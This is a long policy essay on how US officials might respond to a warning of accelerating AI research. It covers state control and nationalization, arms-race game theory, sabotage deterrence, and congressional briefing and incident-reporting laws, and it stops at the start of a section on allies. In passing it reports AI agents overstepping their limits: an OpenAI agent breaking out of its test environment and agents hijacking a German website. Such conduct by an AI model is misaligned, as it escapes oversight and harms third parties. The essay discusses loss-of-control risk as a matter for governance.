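The same warning about accelerating AI can lead a president to see a threat to the nation or a threat to humanity. A president who sees a threat to the nation will worry that a rival will develop advanced AI first, and the natural response is to try to win, with more chips, fewer delays, tighter secrecy and perhaps a state project. If the president instead sees a threat to humanity, the danger is the technology itself, and working with the rival to restrain it starts to make sense.

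Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied this choice in a dissertation summarised in the memorial post *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*. He asked why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone. He compared three attempts at macrosecuritization (treating something as a threat to a group larger than one state): international control of atomic energy (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. He found that great powers can agree on extraordinary measures when they see humanity as what they must protect, but that they fear each other more than the shared danger when they put national security first.

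In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working, and tested its own bomb three years later. Countries did agree to ban biological weapons, but the treaty had no inspections and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Agreeing that humanity is in danger evidently isn't enough without a way to detect cheating.

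Leaders may also talk about national security because they already face a dangerous rival, in which case the talk changes little. Three cases are too few to rule this out, and Sears lists the stability of the balance of power as one of three factors that decide which version wins. But the other two are the influence of domestic groups and the beliefs of political leaders, and the wording of a warning could affect both. A company that wants restraint should therefore say plainly that the danger is losing control of the technology, and leave out comparisons with China that the recipient doesn't need.

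Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, respond to Sears's earlier work by asking whether a security policy meant to protect humanity would safeguard it or globalise power. A government that claims to act for the whole species could try to justify broader emergency powers than one that claims to act for its own citizens.

### Three kinds of state control

People who argue about nationalization often mean different things by it. A government can control an AI project in at least three ways:

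- Ownership means holding shares or other property. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but no seat on its board.
- Operating control means that officials decide what the company does from day to day, whoever owns it.
- Control by conditions leaves the owners and managers in place, but they must meet official demands to sell a product, win contracts or avoid penalties. The June 2026 order against Anthropic worked this way.

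Ownership can bring very little control, as with Intel, but a government can also gain some control without investing. When a Japanese company bought US Steel in 2025, the US government contributed no money but received a "golden share", which lets it veto some of the company's decisions.

### From alarm to ownership

A government that moved from a warning to ownership would probably do so in stages, with different legal powers at each one.

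State control would begin with the president declaring a national emergency, which the National Emergencies Act of 1976 allows with a signature. The declaration makes available only the special powers in more than 100 provisions of other laws. The president has to cite a specific law, and Congress didn't write any of these laws with AI developers in mind. Courts also sometimes read them narrowly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents often use for sanctions, didn't authorise President Trump's tariffs. Congress can end an emergency, but it usually needs two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto.

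Secrecy would come next. Officials can classify their own assessment of the evidence, though usually not the company's original records. Classifying the assessment makes later steps easier because fewer people can question whether the alarm was justified.

Officials would then want the company to tighten its security, and their main tool for this is the government contract. A company that wants classified work must get clearance for its facilities, use cleared staff for that work and limit foreign influence over its management. It can avoid these demands by turning down the work, but refusing the government can lose it more than one contract, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk.

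The government could also try to control who uses the company's models. Export controls allowed the Commerce Department to do this in June, but they apply to foreign access. They don't give officials general power over what Americans do with a model in the United States, or over research inside the company.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government more power over domestic business. It lets a president make companies accept government orders and fill them first, and direct how they use scarce materials, services and facilities. It also lets the government demand information from industry, a power Biden used to require AI companies to report test results. In February 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to remove the company's limits on military use of its models. He said this contradicted the threat to label the company a security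 risk, because the act is for things the country needs.

A company may reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, but it is unclear whether a model without its usual safeguards would qualify. The act is also meant to get things made. An official could try to slow a company's research by assigning its computing power to someone else, but that would be a new use of the law, and the company would probably sue.

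### The steel mills and the limits of seizure

A president acting alone faces the clearest legal barrier when trying to take operating control. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies kept their property, and their own managers went on running the mills for the government.

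In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman couldn't seize the steel mills without authority from Congress. In the best-known opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power in 1947, so Truman's claim was in the weakest group.

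A president who wanted to seize an AI company would also struggle to find a law that allowed it. The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Selective Service Act, mainly a draft law, still lets a president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for certain military supplies. The government admitted in 1952 that it hadn't met that law's conditions, and applying them to a company that trains AI models would require a strained reading.

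The Supreme Court ruled 55 days after Truman seized the steel mills, which is fast for a court. If AI were progressing ten times faster than it is today, it would advance as much in that time as it now does in about 18 months. Truman could also return the mills on the day of the ruling. But officials who had controlled an AI company for two months could have copied its model weights, and a court couldn't be sure of getting every copy deleted.

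The government would need an act of Congress to take permanent ownership of an AI company without its owners' consent, and the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay them fair compensation. OpenAI was worth $852 billion after its March 2026 funding round, so taking half of it would cost about $426 billion.

Researchers who object to a government takeover can also obstruct it by resigning, because an AI company has been worth much less without them. But Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, and a government would need fewer willing people as that share rose. Acceleration would therefore weaken one of the main obstacles to a takeover when officials had the most reason to want one.

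### The case for a government project

The best-known forecast of state control is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be closely involved in a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Aschenbrenner didn't expect officials to do the research, and thought the arrangement might look more like the Pentagon's relationship with a defence contractor.

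Aschenbrenner bases the forecast on worries that start-ups can't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a chief executive would command something as powerful as a weapon of mass destruction without the checks that apply to a military chain of command. He also doubts that a treaty could replace the project, since a lead of a few months might be decisive and either side could break out of the agreement.

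The essay presents the threat almost entirely as a national one, mentioning national security 31 times and humanity six times. Leicht objects in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that people often portray AI's move into national security as a foregone conclusion when it isn't one. Officials who believe a state race is inevitable have little reason to look for alternatives, so predicting one could help cause it.

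*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what such a project would require. Over 12 months, the authors' company, Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and special forces operators. Harris and Harris conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If so, faster research at an American company also helps China, and the United States has no real lead until it secures the labs.

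Harris and Harris suggest the Department of Energy as the most likely owner because it has experience with supercomputers, secure infrastructure and nuclear materials. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, some of them inside the government, doubted that officials could run the project day to day. They therefore propose a partnership in which the government supervises at a high level and oversees security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Private investors would still pay for much of the research. Large cloud companies alone expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget.

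Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and the published report has long redactions, so outsiders can't easily check it. The choice of people to interview may also have affected the answers. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously, but those professionals' job is to defend the country against both.

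Some of their advice doesn't require a government project. They heard repeatedly that policy teams and executives filter what companies tell the government, and they want officials to hear directly from the companies' researchers. That would help a government receive an acceleration warning even if it never took control of AI projects.

### What rivals might do

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a national project also count against it. If superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, as the project's supporters assume, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might keep pace by stealing its results or, if they couldn't spy on it, attack it before it was finished.

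Even a country that won the race might lose control of the AI it built. An overwhelming advantage over every other military would probably require extremely rapid progress, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling the system. If the system did obey its operators, those few people would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, and an American victory could end the democracy the project was supposed to defend.

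Katzke and Futerman describe the result as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back yields an average of 10p and racing yields 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

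That threshold is low because the payoff for a solo victory is set at only 2. If it were 9, the threshold would be 50%, and if it were above 10, each state would do better to race whatever the other did. So the argument depends on whether the winner could keep control of the technology and of its own government. An adviser who convinces a president that the winner would probably keep control of both has also made a strong case for racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is similarly hopeful about restraint, arguing that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

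Any such agreement needs verification. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Harris and Harris reply that the necessary technology, such as tamper-proof monitoring built into chips, is years away. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also see a problem with verification, because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical (in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Automated AI research seems to fit their description better than Katzke and Futerman's, since it uses the same data centres and many of the same models as the commercial business.

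Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage can create stability between rival countries that don't trust each other. They say any country making a bid for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage it, first through espionage and covert hacking and, if those fail, perhaps through strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI, which would be hard to hide and would invite sabotage.

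Deterrence of this kind works only if rivals can see when someone crosses the line. Harris and Harris's sources agreed that nobody could hide the energy use of a giant new computing cluster. But an existing data centre might look much the same from outside even if its research ran ten times as fast. Rivals would have to guess, and a leaked acceleration warning could become their best evidence. An American report written to encourage caution might convince China that it had only weeks left to attack.

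How they would react depends on what they believed superintelligence could do. In the same collection of essays, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI probably couldn't destroy a well-prepared country's nuclear forces in one strike. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that what leaders believe matters more, because a leader who wrongly expects such a strike may still attack first. The danger could also start with a dispute over something other than AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

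A secret American project is risky even if the United States would use superintelligence well, because rivals who discovered the project and the warning by spying might assume the worst. Announcing that there had been a warning, without giving its details, and publishing a plan for restraint would give them less reason to do so.

### One project or several

If the government took a larger role, it could combine the leading companies into one project or supervise several. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared these options in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most tasks.

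A single project would end the race between American companies but might make China race harder. It would have fewer sites to defend and more government help, but would be a more attractive target for spies. Hadshar and Davidson weren't sure about the overall effect on racing or security. They were more confident that one project would concentrate power, because there would be no competitors to offer an alternative or expose abuses. They concluded that centralising was probably a bad idea.

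The best argument for merging AI projects is that competition may leave each of them too little time for safety. A merged project with a one-year lead could spend six months testing its systems, while three companies a month apart might each feel unable to stop. Merging helps only if the project's leaders use the lead for safety work, and a government that sees itself in a race with China may not let them.

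Acceleration could also leave in effect only one project without any government decision, if one company's research sped up tenfold and its competitors' didn't. To keep several projects going, officials would then have to slow the leader or share its advances, and they would have to know about the acceleration early enough to do it.

### The argument about public ownership

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects both hard nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, and soft nationalization through equity stakes or profit-sharing. He argues that under either, officials would end up choosing which companies to support, which technical approaches to pursue and which uses to allow. He thinks markets find good ideas better than officials do, and that ordinary taxes and general regulations could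 deal with most of the concerns.

This argument is persuasive about products, where a bad choice by officials means worse software. It is less persuasive about acceleration, since a person who fears an intelligence explosion may want innovation to slow down. But Thierer's warning about favouritism still applies, because an official whose government owned shares in one AI company would have a reason to treat it more leniently than its competitors.

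Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) makes a left-wing case for the government to seize AI companies without compensating their owners. Ackerman points to insiders who keep building AI while saying it might kill everyone. Outsiders, he argues, cannot tell whether these insiders are right or are promoting their stock. He therefore sees AI as a question of sovereignty, meaning whether the public or a few very rich people should hold this much power.

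Ackerman names the Defense Production Act as the legal means of seizure, but the act no longer lets the government requisition property, and the Constitution would require compensation in any case. Ackerman also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, yet a seizure under a national security law would give that same state control of the companies' models. Public ownership would give ordinary people more say only if Congress created an owner that had published accounts and independent inspectors and that the president couldn't direct at will.

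### What war games can add

No government has yet had to respond to an intelligence explosion, so some researchers use role-playing games to study how one might. The most extensive published account is *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues. It draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, run over four years, in which small teams play governments and technology companies as AI advances.

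Corporate and national interests repeatedly conflicted in the games, which gives the state players a motive to take control. International agreements also came up repeatedly but often proved fragile. Katzke and Futerman cite the most alarming pattern, that states falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. Players in that position could feel justified in attacking because no treaty guaranteed their independence once the leader deployed its AI.

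Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing the scenario *AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario, the White House responds to a leaked warning about the leading company's AI by setting up a joint committee of officials and company leaders to oversee it. The White House also considers replacing the company's chief executive but backs down after employees protest. This arrangement combines operating control with control by conditions, without state ownership.

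These exercises are better at showing how a state takeover might happen than how likely it is. The account of Intelligence Rising relies on what the people running the games noticed and doesn't measure how often states took over. *AI 2027* is a written scenario with a chosen outcome. The rules also determine much of what players can do, and a player who nationalizes a company doesn't face a lawsuit, a hostile Congress or researchers who stop coming to work.

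### How well 2026 fits the path

Events in the United States during 2026 followed the early steps fairly closely and the later ones hardly at all.

| Step | What happened in 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Officials treated Mythos's hacking abilities as a danger to banks and national security | Good, though the alarm wasn't about acceleration |
| Secrecy | The White House kept its testing framework unpublished, and CAISSI stopped publishing research | Good |
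| Security requirements | The framework asks companies to keep models in a high-security environment during review | Partial, because companies take part voluntarily |
| Control over release | Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Good, though the restrictions lasted only weeks |
| Operating control | The government didn't take over the running of any leading AI company | None |
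| Ownership | Trump and AI companies discussed government stakes | Partial, with a different motive |

Aschenbrenner forecast a government project for 2027 or 2028, so its absence in December 2026 doesn't refute the forecast. But the government dropped the June restrictions instead of moving steadily from one step to the next. It kept only the threat of bringing them back, which lets it control AI projects by setting conditions.

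Public warnings can also prompt calls for state ownership. Thierer traces a new round of nationalization proposals to Anthropic's announcement that it considered Mythos too powerful for immediate public release. Telling the public before the president is therefore not enough to avoid the subject of nationalization, although an open debate at least gives opponents a chance to object.

The equity proposals had more to do with money and politics than with security. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies. Trump said he wanted to create "almost a partnership with the American public" and planned to discuss it with the heads of leading companies, according to BBC and New York Times reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). In early July OpenAI reportedly offered the government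 a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion, to reduce political pressure. Techdirt's Mike Masnick saw this as a payment to avoid attacks from the president. If he is right, the government was using its power over the company's business to obtain shares, and control by conditions would have come before ownership.

A 5% stake in OpenAI could affect what officials did with a warning, even though it wouldn't let them run the company. News that OpenAI's research had sped up might raise the value of the government's shares, while an order to slow down might lower it. Officials could restrict Anthropic or Google without lowering the value of those shares. A company or employee thinking of warning the government would need to know which AI companies the government partly owned.

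## Do briefings to legislative intelligence committees provide real oversight?

A secret briefing gives legislators real oversight only if they can check what they hear and act on it. After 2001, a few leaders of the US Congress received regular briefings on a large surveillance programme but had almost no influence over it. Congress's earlier Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had far more power, but often used it to expand the nuclear programme faster. Neither arrangement would automatically bring Congress a warning that AI progress is accelerating, because the law on secret briefings covers government activities, and such a warning starts with a private company.

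### What a president has to tell Congress

Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of U.S. intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned. The president must also report illegal intelligence activities promptly. An activity can begin without the committees' approval.

Agency heads have a looser duty. The U.S. Code (2014) requires them to inform the committees only as far as this is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". An official who wants to delay a briefing can cite that phrase to justify it.

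Covert actions, which are meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role, have their own rules. The president must approve each one in writing and normally tell both committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may instead tell only the "Gang of Eight": the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

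Congress tightened this exception in 2010. The president must now give written reasons for using it and send the other committee members a general description. After 180 days, the president must either brief them fully or justify the restriction again. If AI were progressing at three times today's pace, it would advance about as much in those 180 days as it now does in 18 months.

### Would an AI company's warning count?

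Briefings to the intelligence committees would probably not provide real oversight at first. The duty to inform the committees covers intelligence activities that a US government body carries out, is responsible for, or has someone else carry out on its behalf. A chief executive's call to the White House about the company's own research is not such an activity. When Amazon's Andy Jassy called the treasury secretary about the Fable jailbreak in June, the call was a tip from a private company, and the order that followed was an export control. Either would be hard to classify as an intelligence activity.

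What the government does next could bring the warning within the law:

- If the National Security Agency tests the company's model, or analysts assess the warning, the committees can argue that this work is an intelligence activity and ask for the results.
- If spies look for signs that Chinese research is also speeding up, the committees should hear about that.
- If the president orders secret sabotage of a foreign AI project, that is a covert action, and the president might tell only the eight leaders.
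- If an intelligence agency puts the work into a "controlled access program", a secret programme with extra restrictions, it must first notify the relevant committees and congressional leaders. It can't spend intelligence money on the programme until it does.

Whether Congress hears about a warning depends partly on which official receives it. Jay Clayton, who runs Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force", is also the director of national intelligence, so the intelligence committees would have a good claim to see a warning that his staff analysed. Their claim would be much weaker if only the company, the Commerce Department and the White House science office had the warning.

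### The surveillance programme after 2001

In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without the court orders the law normally required. The agency also collected records of Americans' calls and internet use in bulk. The programme ran for more than four years before *The New York Times* revealed part of it on December 16, 2005. The newspaper had held the story for about a year at the government's request.

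Some members of Congress knew about the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance programme almost from the start. On October 25, 2001, the White House briefed the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, and later briefings included other party leaders. Five inspectors general reviewed the programme in 2009 and reported that the agency's directors gave 49 briefings to members and staff between October 2001 and January 2007, many of them after the programme became public. Michael Hayden, who ran the agency until 2005, told the inspectors general that nobody at these briefings suggested stopping the programme.

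Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on July 17, 2003, and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day, by hand because he couldn't show the letter to a typist. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, that he couldn't consult staff or counsel, and that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities." The programme continued despite his letter. He had put a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices so that he could later prove he had objected.

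In March 2004, after the Justice Department refused to certify that the programme was legal, the White House called congressional leaders to an urgent meeting. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the leaders had agreed the programme should continue. Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, three of the Democrats who were there, denied this. Because there was no shared record of the meeting, the administration could cite their attendance as consent.

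The objection that did change the programme came from Justice Department lawyers. They found serious errors in the classified legal opinions, and several senior officials were ready to resign before Bush agreed to changes. Unlike the legislators, who had only a briefing, the lawyers had the documents, as well as the time and expertise to study them.

The legality of such narrow briefings is also doubtful. Alfred Cumming of the Congressional Research Service concluded in January 2006 that the programme looked like intelligence collection rather than covert action. If so, the law did not allow the president to leave out the other members of the two committees.

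### Could the members have done more?

Senator Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, thought the briefings did provide real oversight. When Rockefeller released his letter in December 2005, Roberts answered that senators have many tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". He said he couldn't remember Rockefeller objecting at the briefings they had attended together.

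Legislators do have ways to press their objections. Rockefeller could have written again, demanded the legal opinions, or told Cheney that he would oppose the intelligence budget. In November 2005, Senate Democrats forced the whole chamber into a closed session to complain about a stalled inquiry into intelligence on Iraq, and they got a bipartisan group to review its progress. A private objection can also work. *Time* magazine reported in 2004 that Pelosi had protested angrily about a secret plan to help favoured candidates in Iraq's election, and that the administration had scaled the plan back after complaints from Congress.

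The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting. But the Senate can punish or expel a member. Rockefeller would also have had to expose a programme that he believed might be preventing terrorist attacks, without a lawyer to tell him whether it was illegal.

Roberts's argument is also a poor defence of the system, because it depends on one legislator being brave, well informed and right, with no help. A legislator would need even more expertise to assess a warning about AI acceleration. Rockefeller knew what a wiretap was, whereas even METR's specialists struggled to measure how much AI had sped up research.

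Wider knowledge of the programme led to more oversight. In 2006 the administration briefed both full committees, and in January 2007 it put the wiretapping under the intelligence court's supervision. In 2008 Congress passed a law that allowed much of this surveillance under new rules. Opponents of the programme disliked the law, but hundreds of legislators had debated and voted on it.

### A committee with its own experts

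The phrase "fully and currently informed" is older than the intelligence committees. Congress used it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the new Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme.

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber, and no more than five of each nine could belong to the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission had to tell the committee about everything it did. A 1954 law put the same duty on the Pentagon for its atomic work and made every other agency answer the committee's questions on the subject. The committee had permanent staff with access to secrets, and it could hire outside experts and issue subpoenas. Unlike other permanent joint committees of modern times, it could also send bills to the floor of both chambers. From 1963, Congress had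 to authorise the commission's whole budget each year, through bills the committee wrote.

Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal's 1963 book *Government of the Atom* called the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. A president could hardly run a secret nuclear project without it.

But the committee's members mostly wanted more nuclear technology. In 1949 and 1950 its chair, Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, which the commission's scientific advisers opposed. The committee also championed nuclear submarines and power stations, and in 1957 it produced the law that limits what the industry must pay after an accident. Several of its leading members came from states with large nuclear sites, such as New Mexico and Washington. By the 1970s, critics saw the committee as a promoter of the industry it was meant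 to watch. Congress took away its powers and then abolished it in 1977.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did sometimes inform the public. In 1957 it held long open hearings on radioactive fallout, at which scientists disagreed about the danger from bomb tests. But its closeness to the nuclear programme suggests that legislators would not necessarily respond to accelerating AI with caution. A committee that learned an American company was far ahead could just as easily ask how to preserve that lead.

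Giving staff more access also created a security risk. In January 1953, the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret paper about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train, and nobody ever found it. The committee's staff had sent it to him for comments while compiling a history of the bomb programme.

### Britain's version

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee is weaker than the US Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was. Its nine members, drawn from both houses of Parliament, oversee MI5, MI6, GCHQ and some related work. The prime minister nominates them, but Parliament appoints them and they choose their own chair. Ministers can withhold some information from the committee, and the prime minister can require cuts to a report before Parliament sees it.

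A prime minister can also take a long time to clear a report. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019. He didn't clear it before the December election, and the government then took months to set up a new committee, which published the report in July 2020. A company that warned the AI Security Institute couldn't count on the committee finding out, because the institute is part of the science department and isn't an intelligence agency.

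### Private meetings about AI in 2026

Members of Congress held several private conversations about AI in 2026, but these were closer to seminars than to oversight. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable with AI executives and academics, members worried about Anthropic's Mythos but also asked about pornographic deepfakes, the energy AI uses and whether a model might refuse a military order on moral grounds, according to a news account reproduced by Representative Min's office.

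In July, OpenAI's Sam Altman planned to brief both the administration and lawmakers on the company's next models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models*, 2026). He and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were due to meet Senator Mark Warner of the intelligence committee days after an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private bipartisan briefing for September 16 with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). Cotra, a METR researcher, had investigated the OpenAI breakout, so the group included someone with inside knowledge who didn't work for OpenAI.

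Executives choose what to mention at voluntary briefings. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and that the company's officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reports that little followed from an earlier breakout. Twenty representatives asked the Speaker for open hearings with AI executives, and other members made similar requests, but as of September 4 no committee seemed to be preparing one. With the Senate in recess until September 14 and members busy with the budget, the Iran war and the midterm elections, almost no one in Congress would have been free to deal with a warning that week.

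Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, think private meetings are part of the problem. They blame Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, for doing much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors in 2023, and they objected to his off-the-record meetings at the time. They are right about policy discussions, because voters can't judge a law if they don't know who argued for it. But a committee could examine a company's raw data in private and still hold a public hearing on what the data mean.

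### A bill to notify ten leaders

A bill sponsored by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would make notice of acceleration compulsory. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Moran, 2026) would require developers of the most capable models to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous events and abilities within seven days. The requirement covers attempts to evade human control, theft of model weights, help with weapons and, unusually, evidence that a model can greatly speed up or automate AI research. A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day.

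If a report presented an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have 48 hours to inform ten members of Congress. Even if the company and the department both used all their time, a warning could reach those members within nine days of the company's discovery. That is far quicker than anything in the intelligence laws, though at three times today's pace, nine days would bring as much AI progress as 27 days do now.

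However, the bill covers a model that shows this ability "when unprompted". Much of the research that Claude leads at Anthropic begins with a person's instruction, so a company's lawyers could argue that the company had nothing to report. The reporting requirement also applies only if the company has reason to think that the acceleration could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

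The sponsor's press release, on Capitol Releases, lists evidence that a model can improve itself among the incidents that Congress would hear about within 48 hours. Under the bill's text, this would happen only if somebody first decided that the risk was imminent or ongoing. Less urgent cases have a 30-day deadline, but as drafted it seems to apply only to a company's follow-up reports, so an initial report of a gradual speed-up might have no deadline for reaching Congress. This may be a drafting mistake, and it would be easy to fix.

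The choice of recipients is a bigger weakness. The Gang of Eight has four members from each party. Moran's ten recipients are the Speaker, the Senate majority leader, the two minority leaders and the chairs of six committees, but not the senior minority members of those committees. A party that controls both chambers would have eight of the ten.

| | Intelligence committees | Gang of Eight | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Moran's bill |
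|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears | All members of both committees | Four leaders from each party | 18 members from both chambers | Ten leaders and chairs, mostly from the majority |
| Expert help | Cleared staff | Usually none | Its own staff and consultants | Not specified |
| Would it cover a company's acceleration warning? | Only if intelligence agencies get involved | Only as part of a covert action | No, atomic energy only | Yes, with conditions |
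| Power to act | Can propose laws and limit spending | Can object | Wrote atomic laws and reviewed the budget | None beyond what members already have |

The bill would also exempt the reports from public records requests and stop governments from using them to regulate the company that sent them. That might make companies more willing to report. But agencies could still use a report to respond to a national security risk, so companies would have some reason to worry, given the June order against Anthropic.

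The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, with Moran as the only sponsor, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, someone will have to introduce it again.

### Plans for a committee on AI

A committee dedicated to AI has more support. In September, Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Senator Ben Ray Luján wanted a panel to coordinate AI policy. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from Senator Gallego's office, asks for one from the start of the next Congress and cites the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who had warned about AI that improves itself. Senator John Hickenlooper made a similar request in a November letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office,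 2026) and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Other proposals would include the House. That month, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, argued for such a panel because of the danger from automated AI research. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the Senate leadership, promised a bipartisan joint committee as part of his AI plan, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin wants one with full power to pass laws and oversee the industry, modeled on the nuclear committee of the 1940s (Slotkin, 2026).

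A joint committee would give a company or employee one obvious place in Congress to take a warning. Several committees now have a claim to part of the subject, and someone with a warning could easily choose one that does nothing. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy got its information from a government agency that ran nearly the whole atomic programme. The evidence about AI research belongs to private companies, so a new committee modelled on it would need a law requiring companies to report to it, or would have to subpoena them one at a time.

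Congress can create a joint committee without the president's signature, but a legal duty to inform that committee would require a law, which Trump could veto. Even a resolution to create the committee might need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Hickenlooper expects Democrats to have at most 56 seats. His letter also recommends the committee as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", which won't help win the Republican votes it might need.

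The committee would also need people who can interpret a training curve. Congress closed its own technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding it. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) instead proposes a bipartisan commission of officials and outsiders, like those that followed the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. A commission could design better rules, but it would work too slowly to be the body that receives a warning. The September 11 commission took about 20 months to report.

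### Telling Congress directly

A company can take its own unclassified evidence to Congress on the day it tells the White House, without waiting for any of this. Members could then discuss it with staff and outside experts, which Rockefeller couldn't do. The company should tell both the chair and the senior minority member of a committee, because a chair who was the only one told could suppress the warning to protect a president of the same party, and a minority member usually can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena.

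Control of Congress may matter more for oversight than the wording of any notice law. Democrats will run both chambers from January, so their committee chairs can then demand records from AI companies while a Republican is president. A company can't refuse by claiming executive privilege, as the White House can, but it could still contest the demand for months.

The main risk is a leak. The constitutional protection that covered Gravel would also cover a member who read a company's trade secrets aloud in the Senate. The company should therefore hand over only summaries and let legislators' technical staff inspect the raw data on its premises.

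## When should allied governments be told?

Whoever holds an acceleration warning should tell the allied governments that can test it within days of telling their own government. Other allies can wait somewhat longer. Telling an ally about a danger is much less risky than handing over the AI model involved, so a good reason to delay sharing the model often doesn't justify delaying the warning. During 2026 the US government changed its mind several times about which allies could test American models, so the holder shouldn't rely on Washington to pass a warning on.

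### Why allies might need to hear early

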